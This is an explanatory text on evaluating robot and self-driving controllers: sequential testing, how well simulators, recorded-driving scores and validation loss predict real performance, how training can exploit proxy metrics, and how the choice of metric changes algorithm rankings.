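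Suppose ξ is fixed at 0.5 and the score is either success or failure. Each time the new controller succeeds and the old one fails, X grows by half, so eight such results in a row are enough. If both fail, X stays the same. With graded scores, if the new controller completed six of eight subtasks before failing and the old one completed two, their scores of 0.75 and 0.25 would raise X by a quarter.

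Snyder and colleagues applied this to recorded trials from ten manipulation tasks, five on real robots and five in simulation. Each task compared a controller pretrained on many tasks with one trained from scratch on that task alone. For the success-or-failure scores they used STEP, an earlier sequential test designed for such data. The table gives the total number of trials for both controllers, counting the full allowance when a test reached no decision:

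| Method | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 500 | 2000 |
| Sequential, success or failure | 376 | 1280 |
| Sequential, graded progress | 286 | 598 |

Scoring graded progress required 90 fewer real trials and 682 fewer simulated ones than sequential testing on success alone, and 214 and 1402 fewer than the fixed plan. On an apple-cutting task, 50 runs per controller were too few to separate the success rates, but graded scores separated the controllers after 29. Two of the ten comparisons remained undecided with either kind of score.

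Each figure comes from a single pass through recorded data, so the savings would differ somewhat if the trials were in another order. With graded scores, an older general-purpose sequential test, WSR, needed even fewer real trials (260), so the savings don't depend on N-SCORE. A higher graded score doesn't show that a controller finishes the task more often. The guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same throughout, so it wouldn't apply if the lighting changed halfway through.

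Ranking many controllers is harder, because 15 controllers make 105 pairs and each comparison is a chance for error. The usual remedy divides the permitted risk of error among all the pairs, which makes every comparison slower. When AnyRank, a method by Badithela and colleagues, settles a comparison, it reassigns that comparison's share of the risk to those still undecided. For four controllers from RoboArena, it needed about half as many trials as the usual remedy.

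With seven RoboArena controllers and 5,106 trials, AnyRank could place only the two weakest and left the other five tied. The benchmark's own leaderboard method ranked all seven, but its order for second to fifth place changed with only 2,450 trials.

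## Checking that a test score predicts behaviour in use

Even a perfectly repeatable score may not predict how a controller behaves in use. Few researchers can run hundreds of trials on a real robot or let an unproven car drive in traffic, so they use an easier substitute, such as a simulator, a recording of someone else driving, or the error a controller makes when it predicts a demonstrator's next action. To check the substitute, they score several controllers on it, measure the same controllers in the intended setting, and compare the results.

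### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a laboratory wants to replace trials on a real robot with one of two simulators, and tests four controllers in all three settings:

| Controller | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| D | 90% | 60% | 40% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line, from −1 to 1:

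r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The real results differ from their mean by −35, −5, 5 and 35 points, and the Simulator 1 results differ from theirs by −25, 5, −5 and 25. The products of the paired differences add up to 1700. The squared differences add up to 2500 for the real results and 1300 for Simulator 1, so r is 1700/√(2500 × 1300), or 0.94. For Simulator 2, r is 0.67.

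Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If d is the difference between a controller's two ranks and there are n controllers without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Each simulator's ranking swaps one pair of neighbouring controllers, so two controllers are each one place out, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 for both.

The two swaps are not equally serious. Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which are only 10 points apart on the real robot. Simulator 2 puts C above D, so a laboratory that relied on it would lose 30 points of real success. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to capture this difference. For each controller, they look at every other controller that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest gap in real performance. The MMRV is the average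 of these gaps:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × (1 if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0)

Simulator 1 has an MMRV of (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5 points, or 0.05. Simulator 2 has (0 + 0 + 30 + 30)/4 = 15 points, or 0.15. A tie in the simulator also counts as a violation if the real results differ. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the MMRV was above zero only because two controllers had the same predicted score but differed by one success in the real tests.

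Both simulators underestimate success by 20 points on average, and none of the three measures shows this. The underestimate is harmless when choosing between controllers, but it can make a controller that would reach a pass mark appear to fall short, so researchers should also report the average gap.

Li and colleagues also warn that the Pearson correlation, like the intraclass correlation described earlier, depends on how much the tested controllers differ in performance. If they all perform about equally well, the correlation mostly reflects noise, and including a few very poor controllers can raise it.

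### Simulators and real robots

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, made this comparison for robots that navigate indoors. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it, and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator used in a 2019 navigation competition. They ran nine controllers on the same routes in the simulator and on a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

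One robot navigation study measured success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length), which gives a successful run less credit the further its path exceeds the shortest one. Under simulator settings close to those of a competition, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in the simulator, so the simulated success rate barely separated controllers that differed widely on the real robot.

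Part of the problem was how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, as characters do in many video games. The simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through an obstacle. Controllers learned to cut corners by driving into walls, which doesn't work on the real robot because it stops when its bumper touches something.

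Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of simulated motor noise, and kept the one with the highest correlation. It had no motor noise, like the original, so switching off sliding accounts for the whole improvement:

| Agreement with the real robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
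| Misordered pairs by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| MMRV, SPL | 0.11 | 0.04 |

(The MMRV figures follow from the average SPL that Kadian and colleagues give for each controller.)

One controller trained with sliding on scored 0.80 in the original simulator, close to the best controller's 0.81. On the real robot, it scored 0.61 and the best controller scored 0.74. With sliding off, they scored 0.64 and 0.70 in the simulator. Some of the same researchers also switched sliding off in a later study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020).

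The final correlations are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same nine controllers and the same room used to choose the settings.

Li and colleagues did a similar check for robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of approximate simulations of common laboratory tasks. The controllers had learned from real data, and the simulator was used only to evaluate them. Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated joints until replayed actions produced the recorded motions. They put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Across three tasks, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.924, and the average MMRV was 0.056.

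The six controllers in this comparison included three stages of a single training run, one of them from the very beginning, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get. A separate test gives better evidence, because the simulator revealed a weakness that nobody had yet looked for on the real robot. In the simulator, Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3 per cent of runs with one of the adjusted versions, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

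Making only part of a simulator more realistic can make it worse at predicting real performance. On drawer tasks with three controllers, the MMRV (lower is better) was 0.087 without visual matching. Matching the background and drawer but not the arm raised it to 0.142, while matching all three lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistent appearance disrupts the controllers.

More recent simulators have been compared with RoboArena, the real-robot benchmark described earlier. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on picking tasks, using 752 real trials, and less certain results for opening and closing objects. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports good agreement with real results for its own simulator, but not for LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Like the success rate in Habitat, LIBERO had become too easy to separate good controllers from poor ones. Nearly all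 of them scored between 90 and 95 per cent on it, although some performed well on real robots and others poorly.

Some researchers have replaced the physics simulator with a video model, which generates what the robot's cameras would show after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight versions of a controller correctly this way, though the predicted success rates were too low. *PolaRiS* tried a video model in more varied scenes and found clear misrankings, with an MMRV of 0.22. *RoboWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's leaderboard for eight controllers, using 100 hours on a graphics processor.

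A high overall correlation can hide errors among the best controllers, which are the ones that matter when choosing. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two video models on eight controllers. One of the models had a correlation of 0.91, but its predictions for the three best controllers were:

| True success | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best controller came last of the three. The other model, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. However, the "true" figures came from LIBERO, which is a simulator, so the comparison tests whether a video model can replace a simulator. It does not test whether either one matches a real robot.

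### Recorded driving and live driving

The easiest way to test a driving controller is to show it a recording of another driver and compare their choices. Researchers call this open-loop evaluation, because the controller's actions have no effect on what it sees next. In closed-loop evaluation, the controller drives the car, so a small error can put the car in a position where the next decision is harder. The studies below run their closed-loop tests in simulators, so they don't establish that the results hold on real roads.

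Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer in the CARLA driving simulator for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They compared each network's steering error on recordings with its success rate when it drove through an unfamiliar town. In the half of the results with the lowest steering error, the correlation between error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39.

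The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the driver's steering had been deliberately disturbed, and to 0.77 with views from two extra cameras angled to the sides. These recordings show the road as it looks from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether a network can recover.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar average errors. One crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large but brief mistake in a turn. Averaging over a long recording hides such a mistake, because one second of bad steering is less than 0.2 per cent of a ten-minute drive.

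Some other ways of measuring error worked better. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.61. Counting how often a network chose the wrong direction (left, right or straight) gave 0.65, and counting how often it missed the correct angle by more than a set proportion gave 0.64. But adding up errors over several steps, which ought to reveal a car that keeps drifting the same way, did not help.

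These improvements did not carry over to harder driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the direction and proportion measures on more demanding CARLA routes and found correlations with the driving score of 0.22 and 0.56, respectively. Its own measure reached 0.69. A substitute that passed its check on easy tasks therefore needs to be checked again when the tasks change.

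A controller with a better recorded score than another can have a worse live score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested controllers both ways in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The recorded score measures how closely the controller predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds, while the live score depends on collisions, progress, comfort and similar outcomes.

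| Controller | Live score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 86 |
| GC-PGP | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 84 |

Without the last row, the rank correlation is −0.77. IDM, a simple formula for following a lane and keeping a safe distance, sometimes takes a different lane from the human driver. This lowers its score on the recording but does no harm on the road. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane well, but when it drives, its small errors can build up until the car leaves the road.

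The last row shows that a recorded score may have little to do with how the car drives. In nuPlan, the software that steers the car uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Dauner and colleagues adjusted the rest of PDM-Closed's plan to look more like a human's. The recorded score doubled, but the car drove exactly as before. An earlier version of the adjusted planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged recorded and live scores.

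### Scoring a short simulated drive

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise. The controller sees a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds, once. A simple simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the benchmark scores what happens:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

The score measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions (NC), stays on the road (DAC), makes progress (EP), keeps a safe time gap (TTC) and drives comfortably (C). A car loses no points for safely choosing a different lane from the human driver's. Across 151 controllers, this score agreed better with nuPlan's live score than nuPlan's own recorded score did.

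The choice of scenes also affected the scores. On the full set of recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction constant scored 79, compared with 91 for human drivers. After the researchers removed the easy scenes and those with faulty labels, the constant-speed car scored 22 and human drivers scored 95.

In NAVSIM's first version, the controller plans only once and never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as open-loop. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage for the second version in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Before the test, they generate images of the view from places the car might have reached after four seconds. The controller plans again from each place, and the results from places nearest to where its first plan ended count most. The final score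 is the product of the two stages' scores.

Across 83 controllers, the second stage raised the correlation with live scores from 0.83 to 0.89. But these controllers received a map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the check did not test how a camera-based controller reacts to flaws in the generated images.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with live scores on Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark of short routes. The rank correlation was 0.90 across the eight controllers with both scores. SafeDrive's rank changed the most, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive.

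Wang and colleagues say SafeDrive scored lower on Bench2Drive because its caution earned it penalties for driving slowly, but their own data make this doubtful. The Bench2Drive scores they used don't deduct points for slow driving, which the benchmark reports separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. Chance may account for some of SafeDrive's 7-point gap behind Hydra-NeXt, since the same controller's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

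### Validation loss and task success

In imitation learning, a controller learns to copy demonstrations. Researchers usually set some demonstrations aside and measure the controller's average error in predicting the actions in them. This error is called the validation loss, and in many other kinds of machine learning it is a sensible way to choose which version of a model to keep.

Choosing the version of a robot arm's controller with the lowest validation loss can give very poor results. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the robomimic study, compared the validation loss of versions saved throughout training with their success in simulation. On Square, in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg, the best version succeeded in 80.7 per cent of runs and the one with the lowest loss in 2.7 per cent. On Transport, a task for two arms,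 the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 per cent. Success often rose even as the loss rose, and using more validation data did not improve the choice.

A controller can have a lower mean squared error than another and still do worse at the task. Suppose a demonstration has 200 steps, and a controller must be accurate to within 5 millimetres during the 10 steps of the grasp. One controller is 2 millimetres off throughout, so its mean squared error is 4. Another is 1 millimetre off for 190 steps and 7 millimetres off during the grasp, so its mean squared error is (190 × 1 + 10 × 49)/200 = 3.4. The second has the lower error but misses the object. Mean squared error also penalises a controller for reaching around an obstacle on the left when the demonstrator went right, even if both ways work.

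Results from real robots agree with the robomimic study. When Li and colleagues used validation loss to rank the six controllers described above, the correlation with real success was 0.308 and the MMRV was 0.375, far worse than with their simulator. In late 2025, *PolaRiS* again found a low correlation on real robots.

Prediction error may be more useful for comparing controllers of the same design. Wang and colleagues describe research at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which live failures fell predictably with prediction error as one family of models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

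### When training exploits the substitute

All these correlations describe the controllers that the researchers happened to test. Suppose the laboratory in the first example chooses Simulator 1 and trains a fifth controller, E, in it. E discovers a fault like wall sliding and succeeds in 95 per cent of simulated runs, but in only 10 per cent of real ones. Repeating the check with E included gives very different results:

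| Measure | A to D | A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| MMRV | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The original figures were correct for controllers A to D, but they did not reveal the fault because none of those controllers used it. Training can produce behaviour that ordinary controllers never show, as when the automated cars described earlier learned to block the on-ramps. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the same warning about video models checked only on familiar controllers.

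The six controllers in the SIMPLER comparison had learned from real data, so they had no opportunity to learn the simulator's faults. The correlation of 0.924 is therefore a reason to use SIMPLER for comparing controllers like these, but not for training new ones. Kadian and colleagues found wall sliding because their controllers had trained in Habitat.

Two formal definitions describe how a substitute score, or proxy, can fail. In the first, given by Skalse and colleagues and described earlier, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of controllers in the opposite order to the true reward. Simulator 1 was therefore hackable before E existed, because it ranked B and C in the wrong order. The definition does not distinguish that small error from ranking E above D.

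Laidlaw and colleagues use a definition that tolerates small errors. They start from a base controller, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and look at the situations and actions that occur when it runs. A reward counts as a proxy if, over those steps, it has a positive correlation with the true reward. This excludes rewards that nobody would have reason to use, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. If J̃ is a controller's expected return on the proxy and J its expected return on the true reward, the proxy is hackable when the controller that maximises J̃ has a lower J than the base controller:

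J(π that maximises J̃) < J(π_base)

The correlation here is between rewards at individual steps of one controller, whereas the correlations earlier in this section compare whole controllers. Suppose a delivery robot has three kinds of step:

| Kind of step | Simulated reward | Real reward | Base controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 50% of steps | 0% |
| Driving normally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
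| Pushing into a wall | 3 | −2 | 0% | 50% |

The base controller never touches a wall, so the simulated and real rewards agree at every step it takes. Their correlation is 1, and the controller averages 0.5 on both. If training finds the controller that maximises the simulated reward, that controller averages 2 in the simulator and −0.5 in reality. The simulated reward is therefore hackable, because maximising it gives a lower real reward than the base controller gets.

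If the base controller pushed into a wall on one step in a thousand, the correlation would still be 0.95, but it would fall to 0.60 if this happened on one step in a hundred. A check on ordinary behaviour can therefore miss a serious fault if the behaviour that exposes it is rare enough.

One response is to keep the trained controller close to the base controller, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with the traffic simulation. They prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base controller guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the metric correlates more strongly with the true reward. The other is to repeat the check on controllers that have trained on the metric.

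### Repeating the check after training

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, checked whether NAVSIM's PDM score, which several teams now use to train their controllers, predicts behaviour in use. They compared controllers before and after optimisation for this score or one like it, in 288 simulated scenes where the car replans every half-second. They ran each scene once with a tracking program steering a simple model of a car along the plan, as in NAVSIM, and once with the simulator placing the car exactly at the planned position.

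| Controller | With tracking, before → after | Exact placement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

All five models improved with tracking after training, but three became much worse with exact placement. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with exact placement. Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but one possible reason is that the tracking program smooths out erratic plans, so training never had to correct them.

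The three controllers' gains depend on how the car carries out its plans, so anyone who uses different tracking software would have to test the controllers again. These results don't show that the controllers would drive worse on a real road. A real car also has a tracking program and cannot jump to wherever the plan says, so exact placement is not obviously the more realistic test.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the original PDM score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. They shifted 42 planned paths sideways so that the car drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. The other parts of the score stayed nearly the same, and the average score changed by about 0.00002. After training on a score with this gap, the smaller ReCogDrive model's score for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967, and the larger one's fell from 0.980 to 0.974. NoRD's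 rose from 0.946 to 0.963, so such training doesn't always make the neglected behaviour worse.

A designer can run the same kind of check on any metric by training a few controllers on it, preferably with different algorithms and seeds, and saving several versions of each during training. The designer then tests these versions and the starting controller in the setting that matters, to see whether each gain in the score came with a gain in real performance. If real performance starts to fall while the score keeps rising, the designer should stop training before that point or fix the metric.

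A repaired metric needs the same check, since further training may produce controllers that exploit a different fault. Kadian and colleagues' repaired simulator had no sliding and no motor noise, and none of their nine controllers had trained under exactly those settings. Their correlation of 0.875 therefore does not show what a controller trained in that simulator would learn to exploit.

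## How the metric changes which algorithm ranks first

A single table of results can contain enough numbers to rank the same algorithms in two ways. In 2016, Duan and colleagues ranked algorithms by their average return over the whole of training, but chose most settings by the mean minus the standard deviation. If we apply the second rule to the algorithms themselves, using the spread across five seeds, the winner changes on both the Half-Cheetah and the Hopper:

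| Task | Algorithm | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | DDPG | 2148.6 | 702.7 | 1445.9 |
| Half-Cheetah | TRPO | 1914.0 | 120.1 | 1793.9 |
| Half-Cheetah | TNPG | 1729.5 | 184.6 | 1544.9 |
| Hopper | TRPO | 1183.3 | 150.0 | 1033.3 |
| Hopper | TNPG | 1155.1 | 57.9 | 1097.2 |

TNPG is closely related to TRPO. DDPG reuses stored experience, which helped it learn much faster on the Half-Cheetah, but its controllers sometimes got much worse later in training. Stronger algorithms have since replaced all three, so the table is now useful for showing how the metric changes the ranking, not for choosing an algorithm.

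The mean over training estimates how much return a user collects while the controller is still learning, which matters if a robot has to learn while in use. The mean minus the standard deviation is closer to the return a user can count on from a single training run.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalises unusually good runs as well as unusually bad ones. Suppose five runs of one algorithm all score 1000, while another algorithm scores 1000 four times and 2000 once. The second algorithm never scores lower, but its standard deviation is 447, so its final score is 1200 − 447 = 753 and it ranks below the first, which keeps its 1000.

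Both reversals in the table could be due to chance. With five seeds per algorithm, the standard error is about 319 for DDPG's 235-point lead on the Half-Cheetah and about 72 for TRPO's 28-point lead on the Hopper. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because Duan and colleagues took DDPG's settings from an earlier paper but tuned TRPO and TNPG with a rule that favours small standard deviations.

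The average return over all training trajectories gives each trajectory equal weight, so a stage of training that produces more trajectories counts for more. Suppose training has two stages of 50,000 steps each. In the first, the robot falls after 50 steps with a return of 100, so the stage produces 1,000 trajectories. In the second, it lasts 500 steps with a return of 1,100, so the stage produces 100 trajectories. The average over trajectories is 191, but the average over the two stages is 600. Early falls can therefore lower an algorithm's score for the whole of training, even if the robot soon learns to stay up.

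### Two versions of the Hopper

The choice of benchmark can change a ranking as much as the choice of summary. Voelcker and colleagues tested this with three versions of the Hopper: the usual Gym version, the same version without early termination, and a version from the DeepMind Control Suite, another popular set of simulated tasks. The DeepMind version differs from Gym's in three ways:

- The torso has an extra link, so the controller has an extra joint to move.
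- The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and a Hopper that has toppled gets 0.
- A fall doesn't end the episode, which always lasts 1000 steps.

Three of the algorithms learn from rewards. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what will happen next. Voelcker and colleagues trained them with 30 seeds and found:

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without early termination | DeepMind Control |
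|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learns the task | about the same | struggles |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | no reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about the same | no reward |

A researcher who used only Gym would conclude that learning a model helps, or at least does no harm, while one who used only the DeepMind version would conclude that it ruins the algorithm's performance.

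Early termination explains only part of this. Removing it hurt MBPO, but ALM did about as well without it and still failed on the DeepMind version. The other possible explanations are the extra joint, the different reward or some interaction between the changes. The experiments did not test these separately.

The algorithms' settings may also have contributed. All three were originally tested on Gym, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the published settings for every version. Moderate tuning did not fix the failure of MBPO or ALM on the DeepMind version, though more extensive tuning might have. TD-MPC2 also learns a model and does well there, so not every model-learning algorithm fails on that version.

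The body, the training reward and the stopping rule changed along with the score, so this is not strictly a rank reversal. It still matters to anyone who reads "performs well on the Hopper" as a general statement about an algorithm.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, uses no task reward. It trains a controller to produce a set of "skills" and rewards the controller when a second network can tell which skill it is performing. In the original Gym experiments, the Hopper learned a variety of movements. When Voelcker and colleagues trained DIAYN on the DeepMind version, the Hopper moved into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and held it for the rest of the episode. They displayed eight of the 20 skills, and nearly all of those were static poses.

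Different poses are easy to tell apart, so the Hopper was doing what DIAYN rewards. Voelcker and colleagues argue that early termination had previously prevented this solution, because the episode would have ended once the Hopper was lying on the floor. The explanation is plausible, but they compared their own reimplementation on one version with published results on the other, so they did not isolate the effect of termination.

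### Final or average performance

Duan and colleagues' average favours fast learners, but how strongly depends on how long training lasts. Suppose one algorithm, Fast, scores 0 in the first stage of training and 1000 in every later stage. Another, Slow, scores 0 for six stages and then 1500:

| Algorithm | Final score | Average over 10 stages | Average over 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1000 | 900 | 950 |
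| Slow | 1500 | 600 | 1050 |

The averages are equal after 16 stages. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking by training longer, without changing either algorithm or the metric.

Some current papers use a similar average, usually called "area under the learning curve". *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes the mean of the normalised return at equally spaced checkpoints, because final scores can hide differences in speed and stability. The average suits a study of how quickly algorithms learn, but the final score matters more for a controller that will be trained once and used for years.

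Algorithm rankings can change with the length of training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) compared algorithms on Atari video games and found that their order after 100,000 steps of training did not hold when training approached 200 million frames. The algorithm that wins a short comparison may therefore not be the best choice for a long training run.

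Reporting the best score a controller reached at any point tends to favour erratic algorithms. Suppose one algorithm's true score is 100, but each evaluation varies with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of ten independent evaluations will be about 131 on average. A steadier algorithm with a true score of 110 and a standard deviation of 5 will have a maximum of about 118, so it ranks second despite being better.

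In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) traced a published ranking reversal to a difference in how two algorithms were scored. Researchers had reported that CURL beat an older algorithm, DER, on 26 Atari games. But CURL's score involved taking a maximum, while DER's was its performance at the end of training. DER did far better than CURL's published result when scored by CURL's protocol. Agarwal and colleagues also trained both algorithms 100 times and scored them at the end of training, and the results strongly favoured DER.

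The same choice arises within a single episode, where a metric can use either the last value or the average. *Metric Aggregation Divergence* (2026) studied this in simulations of many simple individuals, such as a population of wolves and sheep. An optimiser chose policies using one summary of the episode, and a tournament then ranked them using either the same summary or a different one. When the summaries matched, no ranks changed. Rank reversals became significantly more common when the optimiser used the final value and the tournament used the mean, but swapping the mean for the median had no clear effect. Reversals were rarer in simulations where the measured quantity moved steadily in one direction. The study did not include robots, but a similar pattern would be unsurprising in locomotion, where final and average distance should agree well for robots that keep a steady pace.

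### Combining scores from different tasks

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so researchers usually normalise them before combining them:

normalised score = (score − random score) / (reference score − random score)

A controller that acts at random gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. On Atari games, the reference is usually an average human player. The researcher then needs a way to summarise the normalised scores. Agarwal and colleagues discuss four:

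- The **mean** uses every score, but one huge score can dominate it.
- The **median** is the middle score, and it stays the same even if nearly half the scores fall to zero.
- The **interquartile mean** drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest.
- The **optimality gap** is the average shortfall below a target, usually 1. Scores above the target earn no extra credit, and a lower gap is better.

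Three invented algorithms, each with one run on eight tasks, show how far these can disagree:

| Algorithm | Scores on the eight tasks | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 9.2 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

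Algorithm A ranks first by the mean because of one task, B ranks first by the median despite failing three tasks, and C ranks first by the other two measures.

Agarwal and colleagues found reversals like these in published results for 55 Atari games. The ranking of the algorithms changed between the median and the interquartile mean, and again with the optimality gap. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both had normalised scores above 50 on one game, James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level.

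The rankings reversed under the optimality gap because newer algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level. Agarwal and colleagues also plotted the share of runs that exceeded each possible score. IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above scores of 2 or more, but a smaller share above lower scores. When two such curves cross, the better algorithm depends on which scores matter to the user, so it can't be determined from a single number.

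"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean because it resists outliers and needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable result. For a robot, however, the bottom quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean discards, may matter most. If algorithm C scored 0 on its two worst tasks instead of 0.6, its interquartile mean would still be 0.70, but its optimality gap would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. Where a failed task means a broken robot, the interquartile mean needs to be reported alongside a measure of the worst results.

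### References, tasks and tuning

The reference score in the normalisation is a choice too. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest return that any of the compared algorithms achieved on the task. Its description notes that the resulting scores are relative to the study, which has a surprising consequence: adding a new algorithm can reverse the order of two old ones. Suppose random behaviour scores 0 on two tasks, and algorithms D and E get these returns:

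| Algorithm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Normalised mean without F | Normalised mean with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| E | 50 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| F | 200 | 0 | – | 0.50 |

Algorithm F ranks last, but its high return on Task 1 halves the scores of D and E on that task. This lowers D's overall score more than E's, so E moves ahead of D. Using a fixed reference avoids this problem.

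A reference can also come from the training data. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error, using the average return in each dataset as the reference. If random behaviour has a return of 0, a controller with a return of 2000 scores 1.33 when its training data averages 1500, but 0.5 when the data averages 4000. The score measures how much an algorithm improves on its data, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the robot moves well.

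Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 controllers on 114 datasets. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, came first on the 57 continuous-control datasets by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. On the group of simulated robots that includes the Hopper, the winner depended on the metric. IQL, which estimates how good each recorded action is, came first by the interquartile mean, and ACT came first by the optimality gap.

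The choice of datasets mattered at least as much. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets and checked whether the full comparison's winner still came first:

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner by both summaries |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

Many published comparisons are about this size. The original continuous-control test of Decision Transformer, a well-known algorithm, used 12 datasets. By searching through the random subsets, Omi and colleagues found sets of 10 or 12 that put ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ clearly in first place. A researcher could do the same search deliberately, or get the same effect by accident by dropping tasks that "didn't work". The full set of 57 is also only a sample of possible tasks, so its winner is a better estimate of the best algorithm, but still an estimate.

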